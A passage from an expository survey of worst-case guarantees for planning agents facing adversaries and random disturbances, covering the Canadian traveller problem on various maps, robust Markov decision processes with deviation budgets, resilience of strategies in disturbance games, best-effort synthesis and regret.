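Bellitto and colleagues treat each combination of station and time in a railway timetable as a separate place, so the timetable also has no loops, since time only moves forward. The adversary can cancel up to *k* trains. If the agent learns of a cancellation only when the train is due to leave, the same method decides in polynomial time whether the agent can be sure of arriving.

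An agent that learns on arrival about all the cancellations at a station has an advantage. Suppose it can leave at once for a station with a single train to the goal, or wait for a later train that has a guaranteed connection. If the adversary can cancel only one train and the agent sees that the later train is cancelled, it can leave at once, knowing that the train from the next station to the goal will run. If the agent lacks that information, the adversary can cancel whichever train it relies on. But the information also makes it harder to compute who wins, because the agent may have to remember what it learned about later trains. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, and it is NP-hard even when the adversary can cancel only two trains.

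### How the shape of the map changes the ratio

Westphal's map has *k* + 1 long routes with no links between them. Many maps have no such routes, and on those the agent can guarantee a lower ratio. The table combines results reported by Beaudou and colleagues and by Chernyshev and colleagues. An *outerplanar* map is one that can be drawn with no roads crossing and every place on its outer edge. A *solid* grid has no holes larger than a single square.

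| Map | Best ratio a deterministic agent can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any | 2*k* + 1 |
| Single ring | 3 |
| Outerplanar, equal road lengths | 9 |
| Outerplanar, any road lengths | at least of order log *k* / log log *k*, at most about 1.68*k* plus a constant |
| Solid grid, equal road lengths | of order √*k* |
| Solid grid with any road lengths, or grid with holes | between 2*k* − 1 and 2*k* + 1 |

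On an outerplanar map, the agent can go round either side. In Beaudou and colleagues' strategy, the agent explores the two sides alternately from the start, doubling the distance limit each time: 1 on one side, 2 on the other, 4 on the first, and so on. Roads that link the two sides need extra rules, which are the most technical part of the strategy.

The ratio of 9 comes from an older puzzle about a cow looking for a gate in a long fence without knowing which way it is. The cow alternates directions, doubling the distance it searches each time. In the worst case, the gate is just beyond the point where the cow turned back at distance *x*. The cow then searches the other side to a distance of 2*x* and returns. Its wasted trips add up to almost 2(2*x* + *x* + *x*/2 + …) = 8*x*, and the last walk adds *x*. No deterministic search guarantees a ratio below 9, and the same is true on outerplanar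 maps with equal road lengths.

### Doubling the search area on a grid

On a solid grid, the adversary has to use up blockages to build long corridors. Chernyshev and colleagues give an example on a square grid *N* roads wide, with the start and goal at opposite corners. The adversary blocks every vertical road except those on the left and right edges, which leaves long horizontal corridors. It also blocks the right-hand end of every corridor but one. This takes *N*² blockages. The agent may have to try every corridor, walking at least 2*N*² roads when the best route has 2*N*, so its ratio is at least *N* = √*k*. With 100 blockages, the ratio is at least 10, compared with 201 on Westphal's map.

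Their strategy for achieving order √*k* has two parts. In the first, called FollowWall, the agent follows a shortest route until it meets a blocked road. It then explores all the places at or next to the ends of the blocked roads in that road's cluster and rejoins its route as near to the goal as it can. If an open detour exists, there is one that stays beside the blocked roads, because one can pull any other detour inwards across one open square at a time. This step of the proof needs a grid without holes. Each blocked road has at most eight places at or next to its ends, so the distance travelled while exploring is at most a constant times the number of blocked roads.

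FollowWall alone could lead the agent along a very long wall even when there is a short way round elsewhere. The second part therefore confines the agent's search to a square around the start. If the agent finds that no open route exists inside the square, it returns to the start and doubles the square's size.

A short argument gives the same bound as the long calculation by Chernyshev and colleagues. Let R be the distance from the start to the edge of a square, and let *b* be the number of blocked roads inside. The agent travels a distance of order R + *b* in that square. The square has R² roads, up to a constant, so √*b* is at most of order R. Since √*b* is also at most √*k*, multiplying the two bounds shows that *b* is at most of order R√*k*. R doubles from one square to the next, so the total distance travelled is at most a constant times R√*k* for the last square. The shortest open route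 is at least half as long as the last R, because otherwise it would have fitted into the previous square. (If the first square is enough, the distance from start to goal is at least half of R.) The ratio of the distance travelled to the shortest open route is therefore at most of order √*k*.

This bound shows only how the ratio grows. The constants in the proof are large, so the guarantee of 2*k* + 1 may be better when there are only a few blockages.

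The bound also fails if the grid has large holes. The adversary can then use *k* + 1 long rows joined only at their ends, which act like Westphal's separate routes. With three rows of 16 roads each and a budget of two, the agent may have to travel at least 64 roads when the best route has 20. Filling the holes with very long roads has the same effect, because those roads are too long to be useful to the agent.

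The ratio depends on the task as well as the map. *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (Hahn and Xefteris, 2023) considers an agent that must visit every place and return to the start, on a map with a road between every two places. The paper's strategy has a ratio of order log *k*. The agent first follows a short tour, skipping any place it can't reach directly. Each skipped place uses up at least one of the adversary's *k* blockages, so at most *k* places remain to be visited afterwards.

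## What can be guaranteed when the environment is also random?

In the contests so far, the only randomness came from the players' own randomized choices. Most real environments are random even without interference, because wheels slip and deliveries arrive late. If bad luck alone can stop the agent, no strategy makes success certain, whatever the adversary's budget. A guarantee is then a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal, or on the expected reward, that the agent can ensure whatever the adversary does.

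### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a random environment is the *Markov decision process*. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. The agent receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the expected total reward. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and all other rewards are 0, this expected total is the probability of reaching the goal.

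A designer can keep the total reward finite by setting a *horizon*, which is a fixed number of steps, or a *discount factor* γ below 1. With a discount factor, a reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γᵗ. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value.

The *value* of a state is the most the agent can expect to earn from there. With discounting, it satisfies

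v(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ r(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) v(*s′*) ],

where r is the reward, p the probability of moving to *s′*, and the sum runs over all possible next states. With a horizon, a program can start at the last step and work backwards, much as in the attractor computation. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains, an agent with discounted rewards can play optimally without memory or randomness. Linear programming finds such a policy in polynomial time.

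### An adversary who picks the probabilities

Designers usually estimate the transition probabilities from data, and a policy that is optimal for these estimates may do badly if they are slightly wrong. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the designer specifies an *uncertainty set* of possible transition probabilities, and the adversary picks the ones that are worst for the agent. The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

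The computation stays manageable if the adversary's choices at different places do not restrict one another, a condition known as *rectangularity*. In the most common version, *(s, a)-rectangularity*, the adversary chooses separately for every state and action. The equation for the value then needs only one change:

v(*s*) = max over *a* of [ r(*s*, *a*) + γ min over allowed p of Σ p(*s′*) v(*s′*) ].

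For example, suppose that an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that each probability may be wrong by up to 0.1. The adversary moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value from 6.8 to 5.8. This change doesn't limit the harm it can do elsewhere, so the program can solve each small problem separately. Shortest-path interdiction was easy for the same reason when the adversary had a separate budget at each place.

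Under *s-rectangularity*, the adversary still chooses separately at each state, but it must fix the probabilities for all the actions there before it sees which one the agent takes. The agent may then gain by acting at random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability *p* and a bad one otherwise, and a second action swaps these probabilities. If the agent always takes the same action, the adversary can prevent it from ever reaching the good state by setting *p* to 0 or 1, but if the agent picks an action by tossing a fair coin, it reaches the good state half the time for any *p*.

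### When everything goes wrong at once

Rectangularity can make a guarantee far too pessimistic. Suppose a journey has ten stages, each of which succeeds with probability 99 percent normally and 90 percent in bad conditions. A rectangular set has to allow for bad conditions at every stage, which lowers the chance of arriving from about 90 percent to 35 percent. If bad conditions can occur at only one stage, the chance is still 82 percent.

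An uncertainty set can link states, for example by specifying that a storm can hit the coast or the mountains but not both. Allowing arbitrary links makes it NP-hard to compute even the worst-case reward of a given policy. The agent may also need memory, since what it observes in one state can help it predict what will happen in another. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one unknown probability that applies everywhere. The best memoryless policy guarantees an average of −1/3 per step. A policy that observes one move and then assumes that later moves will resemble it guarantees −1/4 per step from then on.

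Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tried to link uncertainty across states without making the problem intractable. In their model, every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few uncertain distributions, called *factors*, which the adversary chooses independently. They give an efficient algorithm and report better simulation results than with an s-rectangular set.

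The later notes by Grand-Clément show that the algorithm works only if each reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state. Under that condition, a memoryless policy has the same worst-case reward as if the adversary could choose the factors separately for each state and action. The guarantee is therefore as pessimistic as with the corresponding (s, a)-rectangular set, even though the states are linked. Any gain over another rectangular set must come from using a smaller set.

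### A budget of deviations

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) links the states through a budget instead. The environment normally follows a nominal model, and the adversary may deviate from it at most *D* times. Each deviation can change both the rewards and the probabilities within that state's uncertainty set. The agent faces no adversary when *D* = 0 and the fully pessimistic model when *D* equals the number of stages.

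In the adaptive version, the agent chooses an action, the adversary decides whether to deviate, and chance then picks the next state. The agent learns after each stage whether a deviation occurred. Let v*ₜ*(*s*, *d*) be the greatest expected reward the agent can guarantee from stage *t* onwards, starting in state *s* with *d* deviations left. After the last stage, this is 0. Before that:

v*ₜ*(*s*, *d*) = max over *a* of the smaller of

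- r⁰(*s*, *a*) + Σ p⁰(*s′* | *s*, *a*) v*ₜ*₊₁(*s′*, *d*), if the adversary does nothing
- min over allowed (p, r) of [ r(*s*, *a*) + Σ p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) v*ₜ*₊₁(*s′*, *d* − 1) ], if it deviates

Here p⁰ and r⁰ are the nominal probabilities and rewards. When *d* = 0, only the first line applies.

The adversary thus weighs the harm a deviation can do now against the harm it could do later. A program fills in the table of values from the last stage back to the first. With 100 stages, 50 states and a budget of six, the table has 35,000 entries. It stays small because each deviation lasts only one stage, so the agent has to remember only how many deviations are left, as when it counts faults in a deterministic plan. The method therefore takes polynomial time even when the budget is part of the input, as long as each search for the worst deviation is fast.

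### A robot with two stages to cross

Suppose a robot must get from *s* to *a* and then from *a* to the goal, and failing at either stage ends the attempt. The first move normally has a 90 percent chance of success, but only 60 percent if the adversary deviates. At *a*, the robot can choose between a shortcut, which has a 90 percent chance of success normally and 30 percent after a deviation, and a main road, which has a 70 percent chance whether or not the adversary deviates. The adversary has a budget of one deviation.

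The program starts with the second stage:

- With no deviation left, the robot should take the shortcut and succeed with probability 90 percent.
- With one deviation left, the shortcut guarantees only 30 percent, so the robot should take the main road and succeed with probability 70 percent.

If the adversary strikes at the first stage, the robot's chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 percent. If it waits until the second stage to strike, the chance is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent. The adversary therefore strikes at the first stage, and the robot can guarantee only 54 percent. The guarantee would be 81 percent against an adversary with a budget of zero and 42 percent against one with a budget of two.

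The adversary does more harm by striking first, even though its strongest possible attack is on the shortcut. The threat alone makes the robot avoid the shortcut, which becomes safe once the adversary has used its deviation.

To follow this strategy, the robot must know whether the chance at the first stage was 90 percent or 60 percent, and it can't tell from arriving at *a*. Grand-Clément points out that ordinary robust models don't give the agent this information. Mannor and colleagues answer that a deviation often comes with a visible sign, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash. In other cases, the outcome would be almost impossible under the nominal model, so the agent can count every such outcome as a deviation and raise the budget by one or two deviations in case a few are only bad luck.

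### When the deviations are fixed and hidden

In the non-adaptive version, the adversary knows the agent's policy and chooses up to *D* states where the probabilities will differ throughout the journey. The agent does not see which states were chosen. The table shows three policies' chances of success on the robot's journey, depending on where the deviation is.

| What the robot does at *a* | Deviation at *s* | Deviation at *a* |
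|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shortcut | 54% | 27% |
| Always takes the main road | 42% | 63% |
| Takes the shortcut with probability 7/16 | 47.25% | 47.25% |

The best it can guarantee is 47.25 percent, compared with 54 percent when it sees the deviation.

Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in this version is NP-hard, even if each state's uncertainty set contains only mixtures of two possibilities. They reduce from vertex cover, which is also used to prove that shortest-path interdiction is hard.

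A simple construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a traveller with no choices starts at a random point in a network of *n* points, each with at least one link. At each point, it reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. Each deviation turns one point into a trap. If *k* traps are placed so that every link has a trap on at least one end, every neighbour of an ordinary point is a trap. The traveller then succeeds only if it starts at an ordinary point and reaches the goal immediately, which has probability (*n* − *k*)/(2*n*). If some link has no trap at either end, the traveller may cross it and get another chance, so its probability of success is higher.

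Computing the worst placement of *k* traps would therefore show whether *k* points can cover every link. On a triangle, two traps cover all three links and reduce the chance of success to 1/6. One trap covers only two links, so the chance is 4/9 instead of the 1/3 that a one-point cover would give.

An adaptive adversary waits to see where the traveller starts and sets a trap there, so a single deviation always succeeds. The adaptive version is easier to compute because it avoids the combinatorial problem of choosing in advance where to set traps.

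Neither version gives a safe estimate for the other. The adaptive adversary does more harm to the traveller, but the robot does better in the adaptive version because it sees the deviation. The budgets also count different things. In the non-adaptive version, a state where the probabilities differ uses one unit however often the agent visits it, but in the adaptive version each deviation on a later visit uses another unit.

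If only the rewards are uncertain, the non-adaptive version can be solved in polynomial time for the usual kinds of uncertainty set. This is because the adversary can't influence where the agent goes, so for a given policy, the harm from changing several states is the sum of the harms from changing each one. The adversary therefore picks the *D* states where it can do the most harm.

### Choosing the budget

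Mannor and colleagues also give a rule for choosing *D*. Suppose that deviations at different stages occur independently, and let *m* be the expected number of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of deviations is no more than

*m* + ⅓ ln(1/δ) × (1 + √(1 + 18*m* / ln(1/δ))).

With 100 stages and a 2 percent chance of a deviation at each, *m* is 2. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so the bound is about 6.6. Since the number of deviations is a whole number, a budget of six is enough. (An exact calculation for this case shows that five would do.)

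If the agent can guarantee a success probability of *q* against six deviations, its chance of success in this random environment is at least *q* − 0.05, because at worst it fails whenever there are more than six. But the rule assumes that deviations are independent, and a guarantee against an adversary was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. If a single storm causes deviations at many stages, the number may exceed six far more often than 5 percent of the time.

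Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive method in a simulated shop over 100 days. The shop could hold 20 items. About ten customers came on an ordinary day, and 20 arrived at once on a rush day. Holding stock cost money, and so did turning customers away. Rushes were easy to recognise, since an ordinary day would bring 20 or more customers only about once in 290 days. With *D* set near the expected number of rushes, the adaptive policy earned about as much as one that knew the probability of a rush. Policies that allowed for no rushes, or for a rush every day, earned less. The rushes were random, so the experiment measured average earnings and not the worst case.

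The budget can also limit the total size of the deviations. A deviation halfway from the nominal model to the edge of the uncertainty set then uses half a unit of the budget. This suits an environment that always differs slightly from the model but rarely differs a lot. A program can solve this version approximately by rounding the remaining budget.

### How fast can the exact answer be found?

With discounting, approximate values are easy to find in rectangular models by applying the equation for v repeatedly, because each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Finding the exact value and an optimal policy is harder, and several papers from 2026 clarify how hard.

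The usual method is *policy iteration*, which computes the worst-case value of the current policy, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and repeats until nothing improves. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, prove that policy iteration takes polynomial time for (s, a)-rectangular sets described by linear constraints, provided the discount factor is fixed. If linear constraints describe the deviations, adding the number of remaining deviations to each state turns the adaptive budget model with discounting into a problem of this form.

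A polynomial-time algorithm may still need more arithmetic operations when the probabilities and rewards have more digits. In a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of states, actions and constraints. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for L∞ uncertainty sets, where each probability may differ from its estimate by up to a given amount. An earlier paper claimed a polynomial bound without proof. It relied on an argument that would need a separate action for every corner of the uncertainty set, and there can be exponentially many corners.

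*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to L1 sets, which limit the sum of the differences. For rounder sets, such as an ordinary ball (L2), it shows that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number, which has not been proved to be in NP.

*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) adds three more kinds of set: intervals for each probability, weighted L1 sets, and Wasserstein sets, which limit how much probability can move and how far. It also shows that a single linear program of polynomial size can represent the exact solution for any (s, a)-rectangular set described by linear constraints. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all such sets would yield one for linear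 programming in general, and whether one exists is a famous open problem.

All of these algorithms need a fixed discount factor. If γ is part of the input, a short description can specify a value so close to 1 that rewards exponentially many steps away still matter. Suilen and Pérez show that a polynomial-time algorithm for this case would solve *parity games*, two-player games of infinite length in which the winner depends on which numbered positions keep recurring. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is another long-standing open question.

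The table summarises the exact results for discounted rewards. "Linear" means that linear constraints describe the uncertainty set.

| Uncertainty set | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (s, a)-rectangular, linear | Fixed | Polynomial time |
| (s, a)-rectangular, L∞, L1, weighted L1, interval or Wasserstein | Fixed | Strongly polynomial time |
| (s, a)-rectangular, L2 | Fixed | At least as hard as comparing sums of square roots |
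| (s, a)-rectangular, linear | In the input | In NP, at least as hard as parity games |
| s-rectangular, linear | In the input | In PSPACE |

In the s-rectangular case, Zhong and Ye show that the optimal value and policy can be irrational even if every input number is rational. For example, an agent may have to take an action with an irrational probability. No linear program with rational coefficients can represent such a solution exactly.

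### An agent that sometimes issues the wrong command

Randomness can also come from the agent itself. In the *trembling-hand problem*, the agent intends one action but sometimes issues another, with known probabilities that depend on the state and the intended action. The name comes from game theory, where it refers to players occasionally making a move they did not intend. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem in automated planning. Its example is a robot that builds an arch from blocks and may pick up the wrong block or put one in the wrong place.

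If the environment is otherwise predictable, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. The probability of reaching a state is the total probability of issuing an action that leads there. The problem becomes a contest when an adversary chooses the outcome of each action, as when a person in the same workspace may move the blocks after the robot does. Chance first determines which action the robot issues, and the adversary then picks one of that action's possible outcomes. The best success probability the robot can guarantee satisfies

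v(*s*) = max over intended *a* of Σ P(*a′* issued | *s*, *a*) × min over outcomes *s′* of *a′* of v(*s′*),

with v = 1 at the goal.

Suppose a robot takes the action it intends with probability 90 percent. It takes one wrong action with probability 4 percent, which leads to a dead end worth 0, and another with probability 6 percent, which leads to a state worth 0.5. If the robot takes the intended action, the adversary can choose a next state worth 0.9 or 0.8, and it chooses the one worth 0.8. The value of intending this action is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.75. Another action with a slightly worse intended result may be preferable if its likely mistakes are harmless.

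This is an (s, a)-rectangular model in which the adversary has no budget and can't affect how often the robot makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues also allow goals that extend over time, such as placing one block before another. They add a record of the robot's progress to each state, which turns such a goal back into reaching a particular set of states.

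## What should the agent do when the budget is unknown or no strategy wins?

A designer can calculate a budget from failure rates, but for many faults nobody knows the rates. The designer can instead set no budget and look for the strategy that survives the most perturbations. *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, 2016) introduced games for this purpose. These games suit rare events that are hard to model, such as a robot arm failing to grab an object.

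In these games, the agent and the adversary move as usual, but a *disturbance* may override the agent's move and take the agent to a position it did not choose. The model lists where a disturbance can lead from each position. It makes no assumption about how often disturbances occur, and the adversary does not control them. Surviving any two disturbances is still equivalent to beating an adaptive adversary with a budget of two.

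Dallal and colleagues solved the problem for *safety games*, in which the agent must never enter certain positions. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extended the solution to many other goals, including reaching a target.

### Three kinds of winning position

In their introductory example, a father repeatedly asks his daughter Alice to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. If she sends her brother Bob, their father may get angry, which is acceptable as long as it doesn't keep happening forever. If she sends her younger brother Charlie, he may break the jug, and a single accident is a disaster. The first strategy survives infinitely many disturbances, the second any finite number, and the third none.

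The same three cases arise when an agent has to reach a goal, as in this example:

| Position | Who moves | Possible moves | Where a disturbance can lead | Disturbances needed to defeat the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | nobody | stays | nowhere | no number is enough |
| Pit | nobody | stays | nowhere | 0 |
| Ledge | agent | to the goal | pit | 1 |
| Slope | agent | to the goal | ledge | 2 |
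| Mud | agent | to the goal | back to the mud | infinitely many |
| Road | agent | to the goal | nowhere | no number is enough |
| Camp | agent | stays, or to the ledge | nowhere | 1 |
| Gate | adversary | to the ledge or the mud | nowhere | 1 |

From the slope, one disturbance puts the agent on the ledge and a second puts it in the pit. In the mud, a disturbance only keeps the agent where it is, so any finite number of disturbances delays the agent, but if they never stop, it never reaches the goal. At the camp, the agent is safe while it stays, but its only way to the goal is over the ledge, where one disturbance defeats it.

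The last column gives the *resilience* of each position, which is one more than its tolerance when the tolerance is a fixed number. Neider and colleagues call a strategy *k*-resilient if it wins despite any *k* − 1 disturbances. But in the earlier work on failed actions that the agent cannot retry, a *k*-resilient plan works despite *k* failures.

### Computing the resilience of every position

The algorithm starts with the positions that are already lost and works outwards:

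1. Find the positions from which the agent loses even without disturbances, and give them resilience 0. In the example, this is only the pit.
2. If a disturbance can take the agent from a position without a value to one with resilience *r*, give the first position resilience *r* + 1. The ledge gets 1.
3. For each value *r* found so far, starting with the lowest, solve the game in which the agent must reach the goal without entering any position of resilience *r* or less. If the agent can't win this game from a position that has no value yet, give that position resilience *r*. The camp and the gate get 1.
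4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The slope gets 2 in the next round, and the round after that adds nothing.

The remaining positions are the mud, the road and the goal, and from each of them the agent can survive any finite number of disturbances. To find out where it can survive infinitely many, the algorithm solves one more game, in which the adversary controls the disturbances with no limit on their number. The adversary wins from the mud by holding the agent there forever, but it can't win from the road.

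The camp example shows why Neider and colleagues needed a new method. In a safety game, an agent can avoid dangerous positions whenever the adversary can't force it into them, but an agent that must reach a goal may have to enter them.

The best strategy never makes an ordinary move to a position of lower resilience, and each disturbance lowers resilience by at most one. An agent that starts on the slope, with resilience 2, therefore still has resilience of at least 1 after one disturbance, and it wins if no more disturbances occur.

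This strategy needs no memory when the task is to reach a goal. The agent doesn't have to count disturbances or know how many to expect, and from each position the strategy wins against every budget that any strategy could beat. Not knowing the budget therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, but the agent may take longer to reach the goal. For example, the robot that had to cross unsafe roads would always collect both spare tyres, even if it never had a flat.

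### What the method costs and where it applies

The number of games the algorithm must solve grows in proportion to the number of positions, so if solving the undisturbed game takes polynomial time, computing the resilience does too. When the objective is to reach a goal, each game needs only one attractor computation. For parity games, the algorithm takes *quasipolynomial* time, as do the best known algorithms for ordinary parity games. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential function.

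By comparison, Neider and colleagues note that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a player can win a parity game while keeping a saboteur's damage below a given level. Disturbances are easier to handle partly because they leave the map unchanged.

The algorithm also shows when to stop testing larger budgets. In a game with *n* positions, a finite resilience is always less than *n*, so an agent that can survive *n* − 1 disturbances can survive any finite number. In the eight-position example, a designer who raised the budget by one disturbance at a time could stop at seven.

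The method works only if the game meets three conditions. From every position, one of the players must have a winning strategy, even when some positions are forbidden. There must be an algorithm that solves the game without disturbances. The result must depend only on how play continues from any later point, not on how it began. Reaching a goal meets this last condition if the agent stays at the goal once it arrives.

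Suppose instead that a robot fails if it enters a restricted room more than three times, and that only a disturbance can push it in. The robot can withstand three disturbances but not four. Without disturbances it never fails, so the algorithm finds no lost position to start from and gives the wrong result that any finite number of disturbances is harmless. Including the number of visits so far in each position corrects the error.

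Some designers care more about the size of perturbations than about their number. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) computes how large a perturbation a controller can withstand, using sets the algorithm already produced while constructing the controller. The paper covers tasks such as reaching a target and proves that its margins are larger than earlier ones.

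### Games with infinitely many positions

A program that calls itself can have any number of unfinished calls, so a game that models it has infinitely many positions. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann, 2019) studies games on *pushdown graphs*, where each position consists of one of finitely many states and a *stack*, a list that changes only at the top. If the disturbances are exceptions in a program, for example, the question is how many the program can handle and still meet its specification.

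An infinite game may have no best strategy. Suppose the agent begins by choosing how many spare parts to carry, with no upper limit. Each disturbance destroys one part, and the agent fails when none is left. Carrying more parts always lets the agent survive more disturbances, so no choice is best. This can happen only if the agent has infinitely many moves available. Each position in a pushdown graph has finitely many, and the paper proves that safety games on these graphs have a best strategy that needs no memory.

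Resilience can also take any finite value on an infinite graph, so repeating steps 2 and 3 may never end. The paper's algorithm first checks whether the agent can survive infinitely many disturbances from the start. If it can't, there must be a fixed number it can tolerate. This is because an agent in a safety game fails at a definite moment, when only finitely many disturbances can have occurred, so a strategy that survives every finite number also survives infinitely many. The algorithm then tries each budget in turn up to a proven limit.

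That limit is doubly exponential in the size of the description, and the whole computation takes triply exponential time. The paper's only lower bound is EXPTIME-hardness for related questions, so a much faster method may exist. If the stack has only one symbol, and so acts as a counter, finding the resilience of the starting position is PSPACE-complete.

### When no strategy wins

An agent that has used up its tolerance may face an adversary that can always defeat it, but its choices can still matter. Neider and colleagues describe two lost positions. The agent can never leave the first, but a further disturbance might move it from the second back to a winning position. Their algorithm gives both positions resilience 0 and may choose either. Dallal and colleagues had already dealt with this kind of recovery in safety games.

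The agent can settle for a guarantee against weaker perturbations. Liu, Chen and colleagues do this in *Opportunistic Safety Outside the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set*, for systems that have left the region where the controller can ensure safety against every disturbance the designer assumed. For each state, they identify a worst-case disturbance that the controller can still handle and choose control inputs that withstand it.

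If no useful guarantee remains, the agent can still choose an *admissible* strategy, which is one that no other strategy dominates. One strategy *dominates* another if it does at least as well against every strategy of the adversary and better against at least one. When the only possible results are winning and losing, researchers also call an admissible strategy *best-effort*, as in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023).

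A rational agent has a reason to avoid dominated strategies whatever it believes about the adversary, because switching to the dominating strategy can never make it do worse and may make it do better. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the adversary is to make a mistake.

In the six-position game used earlier to explain the attractor, no strategy wins from position 5. But an agent following a best-effort strategy goes straight to the target if the adversary ever lets it reach position 1.

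In general, a best-effort strategy follows three rules:

- If the agent can now be sure of winning, it plays a winning strategy.
- If it can win only with the adversary's help, it plays so that some behaviour of the adversary would still let it win.
- If it can't win even with help, it may do anything.

*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) explains that a best-effort strategy enforces the goal as soon as the adversary's cooperation makes this possible. If a winning strategy exists from the start, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones.

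A best-effort strategy always exists. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves this by starting with any strategy, finding a sequence of events after which the agent could do better, and replacing the strategy from that point on. Repeating this step gives strategies that approach one that can't be improved in this way.

Computing a best-effort strategy for reaching a goal requires only the attractor and an ordinary path search, which finds the positions where the agent can win with help. If the environment is described by actions and the goal by a logical formula about the course of events, finding a best-effort strategy is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the environment's description, as is deciding whether a contingent plan exists. It takes doubly exponential time in the size of the goal formula.

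### When the agent also counts its costs

*Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) studies agents that try to reach a goal at the lowest total cost, where failing to reach it counts as an infinite cost. In their papers, the "budget" limits the energy the agent may use, not what the adversary may do.

In one example, a robot arm has to build an arch from two supporting boxes and a top piece, which may be a box or a cylinder. The robot has no winning strategy because a human can move any block back to where it started, but an admissible strategy keeps trying to build the arch. Moving the cylinder costs two units and every other action costs one, so some admissible strategies always put a box on top. A best-effort strategy that ignores costs may use either piece.

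Muvvala and colleagues prove that these games always have at least one admissible strategy that needs no memory. Other admissible strategies need memory because what the agent should do now can depend on which options it has already turned down.

Suppose an agent at a junction can finish with a certain total of 12 units, or gamble on a route that may bring the total to 6 but may never reach the goal. If it had no better option earlier, either choice is admissible. If it passed up a certain total of 10, accepting 12 is inadmissible, because taking the 10 would always have given a lower total. Continuing to the junction is then justified only by the chance of a total below 10, which only the gamble offers.

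The same reasoning leads to a general test for admissibility. At every point, an admissible strategy must either offer some chance of a lower cost than the agent could guarantee from there, or achieve that guaranteed cost when no strategy with the same guarantee could do better. The algorithm checks this condition along every course of play within the energy limit, and it takes polynomial time if the limit is fixed.

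### Is best effort worth anything against a determined adversary?

A best-effort strategy does not guarantee success against an adversary that makes no mistakes. If the human undoes every move, the robot never finishes the arch. But no other strategy would finish it either, so the robot gives up no guarantee by trying, and it completes the task if the human ever stops interfering.

The objection is more serious when costs matter, because an admissible strategy may then give up a guarantee of reaching the goal. In one of Muvvala and colleagues' grid examples, the agent can guarantee at the start that it will reach the goal by going north. Going west is also admissible because it might have a lower cost if the other player cooperates, but that player could then prevent the agent from ever reaching the goal.

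They respond with *admissible winning* strategies, which are admissible and also guarantee arrival from every point where the agent can guarantee it. In the example, an agent following such a strategy goes north and takes a shorter path if the other player stays out of the way. These strategies also always exist, so the agent needs to rely on cooperation only where it can't guarantee arrival.

This answer doesn't help the agent choose among strategies when none wins, even though some are much easier to defeat than others. On the four-place map with the extra road from *a* to *b*, the agent can't be sure of reaching *g* if the adversary can delete one road after each move and two in all. The adversary needs both deletions to stop an agent that goes to *a* first, but only one to stop an agent that goes to *b* first. Both strategies are still best-effort, because the definition gives every adversary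 equal weight, including an odd one that would use both deletions against an agent at *a* and none against an agent at *b*.

A designer who doesn't know the budget can look for the strategy with the greatest tolerance and also require it to be best-effort. For example, an agent that goes to *a* first is certain to survive any one deletion and still has a chance against two.

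## What can be guaranteed when the agent must learn the environment while it is perturbed?

An agent that doesn't know the nominal model can't work backwards from the goal before it sets out. On its first trip through an unknown map, it may take a one-way road to a dead end even if there is no adversary. Guarantees for learning agents therefore cover many attempts, called *episodes*. In each episode, the agent starts afresh, takes up to *H* steps and collects rewards. It can use observations from earlier episodes to choose its next policy.

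### Regret

*Regret* is the reward the agent loses over *T* episodes compared with some other policy:

regret = Σₜ [ vₜ(π\*) − vₜ(πₜ) ]

Here πₜ is the agent's policy in episode *t*, π\* is the comparison policy, and vₜ(π) is the expected reward of π in that episode. If reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns 0, a regret of 100 means the agent is expected to fail 100 more times than π\*. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than *T*, in which case the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

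Papers differ in their choice of π\*. Some use the best policy for the nominal model, scored as if the adversary had done nothing. Others use the best fixed policy in hindsight, which is the single policy that would have done best over all the episodes with the adversary's changes included. The strictest comparison uses the best policy for each episode separately.

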